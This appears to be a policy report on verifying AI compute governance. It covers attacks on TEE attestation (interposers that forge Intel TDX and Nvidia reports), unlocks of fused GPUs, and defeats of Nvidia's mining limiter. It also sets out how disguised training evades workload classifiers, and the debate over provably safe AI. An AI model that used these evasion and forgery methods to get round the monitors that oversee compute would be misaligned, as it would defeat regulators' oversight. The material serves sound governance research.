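In 2015, Intel added Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a protected area of the processor known as a trusted execution environment, to its consumer processors. One of SGX's few uses on home PCs was copy protection for Ultra HD Blu-ray films. Intel withdrew SGX from new consumer processors in 2021, so people who bought them could no longer play those discs with licensed software. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, copy protection on PCs could not sustain the technology alone.

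Intel kept SGX on servers and later added Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Cloud customers use these features to process private data on computers that belong to someone else.

The server versions encrypt memory less securely than the old consumer version did. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel adopted a simpler form of encryption so that it could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the consumer version resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write.

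Since 2025, researchers have exploited such weaknesses with small devices called interposers, which sit between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Reported cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Extracted protected data from servers with Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key for signing SGX attestation reports |
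| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from newer Intel servers, and other signing keys from AMD's protected machines |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Forged attestation on Intel TDX and interfered with protected machines on AMD |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with British colleagues. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for observing memory at about $170,000. They built their own equipment from second-hand parts and said hobbyists could do the same. None of these figures include the months of expert work behind the first successful attack.

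A forum post by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the WireTap attack took under 45 minutes and the TEE.fail attack about 15. *TEE.fail* describes a forged TDX report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its contents were nonsensical.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that makes such attacks harder to notice. Earlier devices for the same type of memory were bulky and had to slow it down. This one runs at full speed, and an attacker needs only one brief visit to install it. It makes the server keep old data in place of new, and the processor can't detect this because the encryption doesn't verify that data is current. The researchers used the device to give their own virtual machine the recorded measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's trusted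 software then produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

### What happened to Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their own protected mode, called Confidential Computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that this mode depends on the main processor's protections. On a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the remote party checks both a TDX report from the Intel processor and a report from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

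Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel report and present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU workloads without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. They didn't need to extract a key from the GPU, because the system they tested didn't verify that the two reports came from the same machine.

A company under an AI rule could use the same trick to present a report from a compliant machine while another machine did the forbidden work. Better software might link the two reports more securely, but it would still depend on an accurate report from the main processor. Some research designs do not address this problem. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to properties of large AI models, assumes that nobody attacks the memory connections or swaps the GPUs.

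### "Out of scope"

The chipmakers don't dispute these results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because SEV-SNP wasn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail and told the researchers it couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) confirms that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks.

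This is a reasonable position for ordinary cloud computing. Large cloud companies have guards, cameras and strict access controls, which the Ritual author considers a real defence against an outsider with an interposer. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use the technology so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the server. They report that some services now accept only processors in known, physically secure places.

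If AI chips were regulated, the data centre's guards would keep strangers out but let in an engineer the operator had sent to install an interposer. The site would count as secure only if the regulator's own inspectors controlled it or could examine it.

Operators can sometimes break a processor's security without touching the hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets the operator of an AMD server read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) showed how software could extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. Makers can often fix software flaws with updates, but an update can't make a stolen secret safe again, so the regulator would have to stop trusting every processor whose secret might have been extracted.

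### Breaking one chip or all of them

Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a card released in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency, shows the difference between breaking a single device and breaking a whole product. It contains the same chip as the A100, a data-centre GPU widely used for AI, but Nvidia used tiny electronic fuses to disable many of its processing units and all but 8 gigabytes of its memory.

In 2026, a software tool unlocked 64 gigabytes of memory on the 8-gigabyte version of NVIDIA's CMP 170HX card. The tool makes a reversible change to the driver and requires no soldering, according to *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). Once its developers had solved the problem, any owner of that version could use the solution.

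Removing the remaining restrictions required work on each card. In November, a researcher called Kate published a way to do this by disturbing the chip's power supply. Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, reports that each card took between one and 48 hours, and that nine of the ten cards Kate examined had 80 gigabytes of working memory. One modified card was 18% faster than a standard A100 in a test of arithmetic speed. Restoring the fast connection between GPUs also required bypassing a check on the card's firmware.

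The extra hardware cost $8, according to the headline of Leong (2026), *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. Tom's Hardware valued the card at $2,500 and an A100 at $20,000 in *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. Nvidia designed the fuses to separate two products and may have put less effort into them than into a check required by law, but an owner still undid factory limits on a chip of the type that AI companies use.

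As a hypothetical example, suppose finding a flaw in an AI chip costs $10 million. If the flaw has to be exploited chip by chip, each chip costs a further $2,000 in labour, parts and ruined chips. If one break unlocks every chip of that model, the extra cost per chip is close to zero.

| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip, if each needs its own break | Cost per chip, if one break unlocks all |
|---|---|---|
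| 1 | $10,002,000 | $10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,100 | $100 |

Attacking 100,000 chips would cost $210 million in one case and $10 million in the other. If each chip cost $30,000, the owner would have paid $3 billion for them, and even the more expensive attack would add only 7%. Cost alone would not deter an owner who badly wanted to break the rule.

Time and secrecy might be bigger obstacles. If each chip took 24 hours to break, 100 workstations would need 1,000 days to break 100,000 chips. A thousand workstations could finish in 100 days, but they would need more staff, any of whom might report the operation. A published driver patch avoids both obstacles, so designers have a strong reason to ensure that breaking one chip doesn't help with the next.

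Giving every chip its own key helps but isn't sufficient. Chuang and colleagues could use one processor's key to forge reports for any other, as an attacker could with a key taken from a TPM, so a regulator would have to notice when the same key appeared to be in two places. Individual keys also don't help if all the chips share a flaw in their read-only code.

### How AI chips differ from consoles

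Regulators of AI chips would have some advantages over console makers. The largest AI workloads run in a limited number of data centres, where inspectors could look for interposers and opened cases, whereas Microsoft couldn't inspect millions of living rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Under such rules, a company that had modified only a few chips would gain little. Chips can also become obsolete within a few years, so a defence that held as long as the Xbox One's might outlast the chip's useful life. AMD is already building protection against physical attack into some of its chips, according to Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

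But attackers of AI chips would be far richer than the students, hobbyists and small groups of researchers who did most of the work described here, often in their spare time. An AI company with billions of dollars of chips could hire many such people, and a government could also use its intelligence agencies, put pressure on suppliers or refuse to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues, who want verification to work even against states determined to cheat, conclude that checks built into AI chips face "severe security challenges". They expect that people will probably be able to get round these checks until research makes substantial progress, and that insecure chips may need replacing.

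The public record probably also makes the defences look better than they are. Gaasedelen presented the Xbox One attack at a conference, and TEE.fail and DDRop were disclosed to the chipmakers before publication. A government that had broken an AI chip would have strong reason to keep it secret, and inspectors might go on accepting its forged reports for years.

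## Nvidia's mining limiter and the difficulty of recognising a workload

The fuses in Nvidia's CMP 170HX disabled parts of the chip for every workload. Also in 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down only when mining cryptocurrency. These cards are the closest precedent for an AI chip that allows some workloads and restricts others.

### Halving the speed of mining

In early 2021, gamers had trouble buying graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted them too. Miners earned Ethereum coins by repeating one calculation as fast as they could, which graphics cards do well. On 18 February, Nvidia announced that its next gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. Wuebbling explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) that Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers and was offering miners a separate range,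 CMP.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limiter. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) pointed out that CMP cards sold for higher prices. Keeping gaming cards away from miners would also prevent another glut of used cards, like the one in 2018, when the boom ended.

The driver on the owner's PC contained the code that detected mining. The card accepted only drivers and firmware signed by Nvidia, to stop owners from substituting an altered driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of this check as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware.

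Nvidia then signed a driver that lifted the limit. In March 2021, it gave developers and Windows testers version 470.05, which lacked part of the limiter's code, so some RTX 3060 owners could mine at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but it had already spread widely and had no expiry date. In *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Smith (2021) expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The driver ran on Windows, which reduced the damage because industrial miners preferred Linux.

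In May, Nvidia added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate". Their firmware required a minimum driver version, much as the shim requires a minimum generation of GRUB. Cards people had already bought kept their full mining speed.

Mining software recovered the lost speed in stages. In August 2021, an update to the program NBMiner raised the limited cards from 50% to 68–70% of their full rate, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. A card that had performed 77 million calculations a second under the limiter reached 108–110 million in a test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. A little later, NiceHash recovered 90% of the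 speed of the two models that had a newer version of the limiter.

In late February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and, by its own account, stole a terabyte of data. Sims reports in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that the group demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter, threatened to publish the algorithm behind it and claimed to be selling a bypass. The group later demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source too.

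Outsiders therefore took about six months to partly defeat the limiter and 15 months to defeat it on most cards. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. TechPowerUp concluded that this change and a crash in cryptocurrency prices, not the limiter, ended miners' demand for the cards. That is hard to confirm because nobody knows how many more cards miners would have bought without the limiter.

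### What a chip can observe

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. Smith explained that it consisted almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, which sets it apart from games and most other computing. Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything else down. Miners also couldn't change the calculation, because the Ethereum network would have rejected the result.

The limiter covered only that one calculation. In March 2021, people reported that someone had cracked the RTX 3060's limiter, but the card was apparently mining a currency the limiter didn't target (TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*).

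AI training is harder to recognise than mining. A chip receives instructions to multiply numbers and move data, and these don't show what the results are for. Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from examples. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the errors. The optimiser update then adjusts those numbers. Inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass.

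The extra steps in training, the backward pass and the weight update, leave traces. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the chip's power use dips briefly during the update, which mostly moves data. But developers can alter these traces by changing the model, the timing and the number format, and by mixing in other work, and still end up with a trained model.

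No single measurement separates training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked at how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte of data it moves. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training.

Even a perfect record of the arithmetic might not show what a job was for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a run that carried out every step of training but discarded each update. The run trained nothing, but the detector flagged all of it, just as it flagged real training.

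### Telling training from inference

Researchers usually try to recognise workloads with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy using the MIT Supercloud dataset, a collection of records from a shared computing cluster. The classifiers used power consumption, network traffic and measures of processor and memory activity. Ansari cautions that this accuracy applies where users cooperate.

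Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could recognise AI training when users try to disguise it. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, taking nine built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, every second. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them.

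Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, but it was less reliable against new ones. In the final round, the evader could study the previous classifier's inner workings. Even after retraining on other disguises, the classifier caught only 43% of one new type and 87% of another. The hardest type to catch changed only a small part of the model and surrounded those changes with inference.

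Disguises that spread training over several GPUs worked much less well, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them. This matters because the largest training jobs need thousands of chips. But the results assume that the owner can't falsify the readings, and the attacks on attestation give reason to doubt that.

An inspector's own meter avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises, although its training data excluded the disguise being tested. For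 the fourth, which was similar to Rahman and Tajdari's hardest, the rate was 48–88%, depending on the AI model. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. A job that would normally take 30 days would therefore take between 42 and 98 days.

One meter on a whole data centre would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings. With a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples.

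Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work between updates, which hid training in 73% of the samples, but over a full day they still caught 87% of these runs. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to train a model equally well. These results are promising, but the readings came from a simulated data centre, and they hadn't checked their simulation of inference against real measurements. Harmless work with a regular rhythm, such as running a large batch of prompts through a finished model, might also be mistaken for training.

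Another option is to make forbidden work inefficient, so that inspectors don't have to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The connection would be fast enough to deliver answers to users but too slow for the group to join efficiently in a larger training job. The limit wouldn't stop training within the group.

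### Why a few false alarms matter

A classifier can be right 98% of the time and still produce mostly false alarms if forbidden jobs are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. The table applies these rates to 10,000 jobs at a data centre allowed to run only inference.

| Hidden training jobs | Training jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
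|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

In the last row, inspectors would have to investigate 316 jobs to find 10. If the operator used the disguise that the classifier caught only 43% of the time, inspectors would find about four and still investigate the same 306 honest jobs. In the original experiment, 97% of alarms were correct, but well over half of the runs were training.

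Frequent checks add to the problem. Checking a chip every 30 seconds means 2,880 checks a day, so a 3.06% error rate would produce about 88 false alarms per chip each day. In practice, the errors would probably cluster in a few unusual programs, which inspectors could learn to recognise.

Combining the results of many checks reduces false alarms. If Kimpson and colleagues raised an alarm for every suspicious five-minute sample, their 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. When they judged each day's samples together, only three of 2,000 simulated honest days led to an alarm.

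The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Inspectors can follow one up by asking for records or visiting the site. But if a licensing scheme had the chip itself block unlicensed training, a false alarm would stop an honest customer's job. Nvidia could let its limiter act automatically because so few other workloads resembled Ethereum mining.

### Comparing work with a declared list

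Inspectors could instead ask the operator to declare every job its chips will run, then investigate anything that doesn't match. The difference is similar to that between antivirus software, which looks for known malware, and Secure Boot, which allows only approved programs to run.

Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult against a determined government. They were more hopeful if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because inspectors could then record what known jobs look like and wouldn't have to anticipate every disguise. Hiding training would also be harder for the operator, because the training would have to resemble a particular permitted job rather than just look unlike training.

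Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a small language model. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

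It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The false-alarm rate during real use could therefore be much higher.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught training that ran alongside inference but mistook all prompt reading for training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector who used someone else's classifier would not know which kind of error to expect.

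The declared list has its own weaknesses. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading. Such an omission would be inconvenient, but inspectors would notice it. A more serious problem is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors are making the recordings. The detector can then accept hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later test the detector by running some training themselves.

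Recordings also need to cover several days. In one check, a detector built from a recording of about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and the detector flagged ordinary non-AI programs almost continuously.

Declarations also help inspectors estimate how much computing took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner can change. For example, 100 operations at two units of energy each use as much as 200 at one unit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the hidden work was 116% of what the chip could do in the whole period using the declared number format. The figure can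 exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format.

If inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the rules also restricted how the operator ran its chips, the limit on hidden computing fell to 5.9% of the site's capacity. At a site with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide as much computing as 5,900 chips do at full capacity.

Kimpson's list contained three activities of one model. A company serving many models would have to declare far more activities, and a company that changed its code every day would keep needing new recordings unless it could prove that the new code obeyed the rules.

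## What could be proved about an AI workload

If every program came with a proof of what it does, inspectors wouldn't have to infer that from a chip's power use. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted such proofs for AI chips, drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. They argued that nothing else could guarantee control of an AI more intelligent than people, since even such an AI couldn't do what is provably impossible.

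### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

Under their plan, a new AI system would go through five steps:

1. A neural network learns a task, such as translation.
2. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification for the finished program.
3. An AI writes ordinary code that does what the network learned to do.
4. An AI proves that the code meets the specification.
5. The hardware checks the proof before running the code.

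People would write the proof checker themselves, and it could be short. One checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has about 300 lines of Python.

The third step is the most unusual. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful deployed systems would "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models looked too messy to verify. They thought neural networks were special only in how well they learn, so ordinary code could match them after training. In a small example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, a network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic tool turned its method into Python, and a verification language called Dafny proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. This is weak evidence that the third step would work for a language model, because people already knew a short program for addition, while nobody has one for translation.

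The GPUs that enforced this would be "provably compliant hardware", which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A "provable contract" would be a rule that secure hardware checks before allowing a physical action, and "meta-contracts" would govern changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote. Terrorists who wanted to use AI to spread a virus would face a check at every stage, from the design software and the data centre's GPUs to the DNA synthesiser and the drones. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get these protections first, followed by GPUs and the factories that make them.

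Their comparison with drug approval puts the burden of proof on AI developers. But drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients. Such trials are closer to testing an AI system than to proving something about it, and Tegmark and Omohundro considered testing insufficient. In the talk, Tegmark asked for a rule closer to those for drugs, which would ban general AI unless there was at least a numerical limit on its risks.

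### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of methods. Tegmark and Omohundro were among the co-authors. Each method has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

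The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues compared this to the history of bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, explained in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model can overestimate the range of possible outcomes, as long as that range always includes the real one. For example, if a machine is safe below 60 degrees, a model that correctly predicts "less than 50" is good enough, even if it can't predict the exact temperature. Ammann thought the approach suited power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification.

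ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme to develop these ideas. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they take effect. By May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme had also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

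ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to its web page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. ARIA still treats this as an open question in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

World models are further behind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents formally verifiable learned models as a "vision", with early evidence that it is feasible. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that a world model can predict accurately and still lead to unsafe decisions.

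### Five claims a chip might check

A chip can check a proof only if someone has written a formal statement to prove. The table covers five claims that a regulator might want a chip to check. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Claim about the workload | Who could write the specification | Cost of a proof | What the chip would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays within its own memory | The chipmaker | Low | A proof about the code |
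| It performs no more than a set number of operations | A regulator, with the chipmaker's definition of an operation | Low | A proof about the code, or a running count |
| It uses approved weights | Whoever keeps the list of approved models | None | A hash and a signature |
| Small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output | The developer, separately for each use | High, and impractical for large models | A proof about the code and weights |
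| It does not help anyone build a bioweapon | Nobody at present | Unknown | Nothing precise |

Memory safety is the easiest property to prove because compilers have produced proofs of it since the 1990s. Such a proof would help keep customers who share a chip separate, but the code that runs a model trained to carry out cyberattacks could also be memory-safe.

A cap on operations is also fairly easy to state and prove, because developers usually fix the size of an AI calculation in advance. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion operations, or 1.2 × 10²². If the cap were 10²², the developer couldn't prove that the program obeyed it. But the developer could split the training into two programs of 6 × 10²¹ operations each,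 pass the weights from one to the other, and prove that each program obeyed the cap.

The chips would therefore have to keep a total for the whole project. If that total were trustworthy, they could stop the job when the total reached the cap, like the monitors that Schneider analysed, and wouldn't need a proof. A proof would still be useful for learning in advance whether a job would finish.

To enforce a list of approved weights, a chip only has to compute a hash and check a signature. Any change to the weights, even rounding them to save memory, would require a new approval. The approval would depend on people's tests of the model. The rule also couldn't cover training, which produces weights that nobody has approved yet.

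Nobody can formally state a ban on helping to build bioweapons, because nobody can define "help" precisely enough. The same explanation of how to grow bacteria could help a student or an attacker, and whether it leads to harm depends on what the reader does with it. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every sentence on a list, but the model could express the same ideas in other words. Blocking all biology would be safer but would make the model much less useful.

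### Why large neural networks are hard to verify

The precise claim about small changes is that the output changes by no more than *d* for every input within a distance *e* of a given input. This makes sense for a sensor reading or the brightness of a pixel. It works less well for text, where deleting the word "not" is a small change that ought to alter the answer.

Even with a clear definition of distance, the proof can be difficult. Suppose a tiny network has one input, *x*, which should be 1 but could be off by up to 0.1. The network calculates 2*x* and *x* + 1, then subtracts the second from the first. The output is *x* − 1, so it must lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

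The simplest verification method calculates a range for each number separately. Here, 2*x* lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and *x* + 1 between 1.9 and 2.1. The method's lower bound on the difference is therefore 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3, and its upper bound is 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3. This range is three times too wide because the method doesn't account for both numbers depending on the same *x*. If the specification allowed a change of 0.2, the network would meet it, but the method couldn't prove this. In a network with many layers, the error tends to grow from one layer to the next.

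More exact methods track these connections, but they take much longer. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If the verifier can't determine whether a unit's input will be negative, it may have to consider both cases. With 50 such units, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or more than a quadrillion. Good tools can eliminate most of them early, and researchers have verified properties of networks with millions of weights. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for useful verification. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro agreed that verifying transformers, the networks behind language models, probably isn't practical.

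Hatfield-Dodds also warned against proofs that treat a chip's numbers as exact. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A chip that starts at 2,048 and adds 1 a thousand times therefore still gets 2,048, but it gets 3,048 if it adds the thousand ones together first. AI chips may add numbers in different orders for speed, so a valid proof has to cover the rounding in every order the chip might use.

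AI can make proofs easier to produce, but it can't prove a false claim. Large networks often give a very different answer after a tiny, carefully chosen change to the input, and in those cases it's impossible to prove that the answer is stable. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate.

### Cryptographic proofs of a computation

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each run, software expresses the calculation as a set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. An inspector can check this proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights. The proof does not cover other inputs or show whether the output is safe.

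These proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system that researchers at the University of Waterloo announced in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Without a proof, a pass over 2,048 tokens takes about 53 trillion operations, which a data-centre GPU can do in less than a second. Producing the proof therefore took about a thousand or more times as long as running the model.

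Training is even harder to prove because it involves so many steps. Another 2024 system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each update of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 updates would take almost three years. An inspector could check the proof in about 0.13 seconds. Researchers have since made some of these methods faster, but the largest AI models have many thousands of times more weights than Kaizen's network.

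AI that could find mathematical proofs inexpensively wouldn't remove this overhead, because most of it comes from extra arithmetic on the numbers in the calculation rather than from finding a proof. AI could, however, help design more efficient methods.

Unlike attestation, a cryptographic proof remains convincing even if the operator has broken into the chip. However, an operator could prove that it had done its declared work correctly and still train a secret model on other chips.

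### The critics' objections

Many of the harms that worry Tegmark and Omohundro happen outside the computer. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answered, argued that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world completely enough to turn them into guarantees about it. Engineers formally verified parts of the landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover, for example, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cited an analysis that attributed only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

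The sharpest disagreement was about DNA synthesisers. Hatfield-Dodds understood the proposal to require a proof that each DNA sequence was safe for humans, and said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and that the proof would only have to show that the machine would make nothing else. The original paper was less clear, because it described AI that would make only designs "provably safe for humans".

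Omohundro's version is much easier to achieve, but it leaves the difficult judgement to the board. The equivalent for an AI chip would be a list of signed programs. The chip's designers might prove that the chip enforces the list, but the programs wouldn't need proofs.

In reply to the critics, Ammann suggested a cautious test instead. Software would compare every protein that a DNA sequence codes for with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject any sequence that might let a virus enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and sequences that produce poisons would need a different test. Ammann acknowledged that the wider defence built on this idea was beyond current capabilities.

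Another objection was that verified systems couldn't compete. Hatfield-Dodds didn't expect ordinary code to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Omohundro responded by proposing to keep the neural network but put a gatekeeper between it and the world. The network would output a proposed action and a proof that it met a specification, and the gatekeeper would check the proof.

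A chip might then need only a proof that the surrounding code sends every output through the gatekeeper, which is far easier to prove than the safety of the network. This could work for a network that designs circuits or controls a power grid, but it doesn't help with a chatbot, because nobody can write a specification for the gatekeeper to check the outputs against.

Dickson also saw the slow uptake of formal methods as a bad sign. A proof that a drone couldn't crash would be very valuable, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would probably be selling them already. Omohundro accepted that the slow uptake was some evidence of difficulty, but replied that AI was making proofs easier to produce, and that more capable attackers were making them more necessary.

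Cheap AI-written proofs largely resolve this last objection for software with a clear and stable specification, but they do much less to resolve the other two. A better theorem prover can't supply missing facts about biology or define what makes a conversation harmful, and proofs about ordinary code don't make that code as capable as a neural network. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. ARIA's cybersecurity projects may provide one for software, which Hatfield-Dodds already considered a good use of formal methods.

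### Whether attackers will exploit everything without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro based their case for proofs partly on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They pointed out that a computer has a finite number of possible states. If no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and they expected a sufficiently powerful, malicious AI to find and exploit it.

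The logic is sound for a system that the axioms fully describe, but it applies only when no proof exists, and usually we know only that nobody has found one. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 640 billion possible memory states, and the shortest proof of a true statement about the GPU could be too long for any computer to write down. A system without a known proof may therefore still be safe.

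A violation can also exist but be useless to an attacker. Suppose the safety property is that nobody but the regulator can produce a signature that the chip accepts. Strictly speaking, that property is false, because a valid signature is a string of digits that somebody could guess. If the best attack took 2¹²⁸ attempts, a computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need about 10 trillion years. Cryptographers therefore try to prove that forgery would take too long, and even those proofs usually assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

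Their claim is more convincing as a warning about ordinary software. Programs often contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, and AI can find many of them quickly, as Wasmtime's developers discovered. A proof that rules out a class of mistakes is valuable against an attacker who uses AI, but the attacker can still look for something the proof left out.

### A proof about a model of a chip

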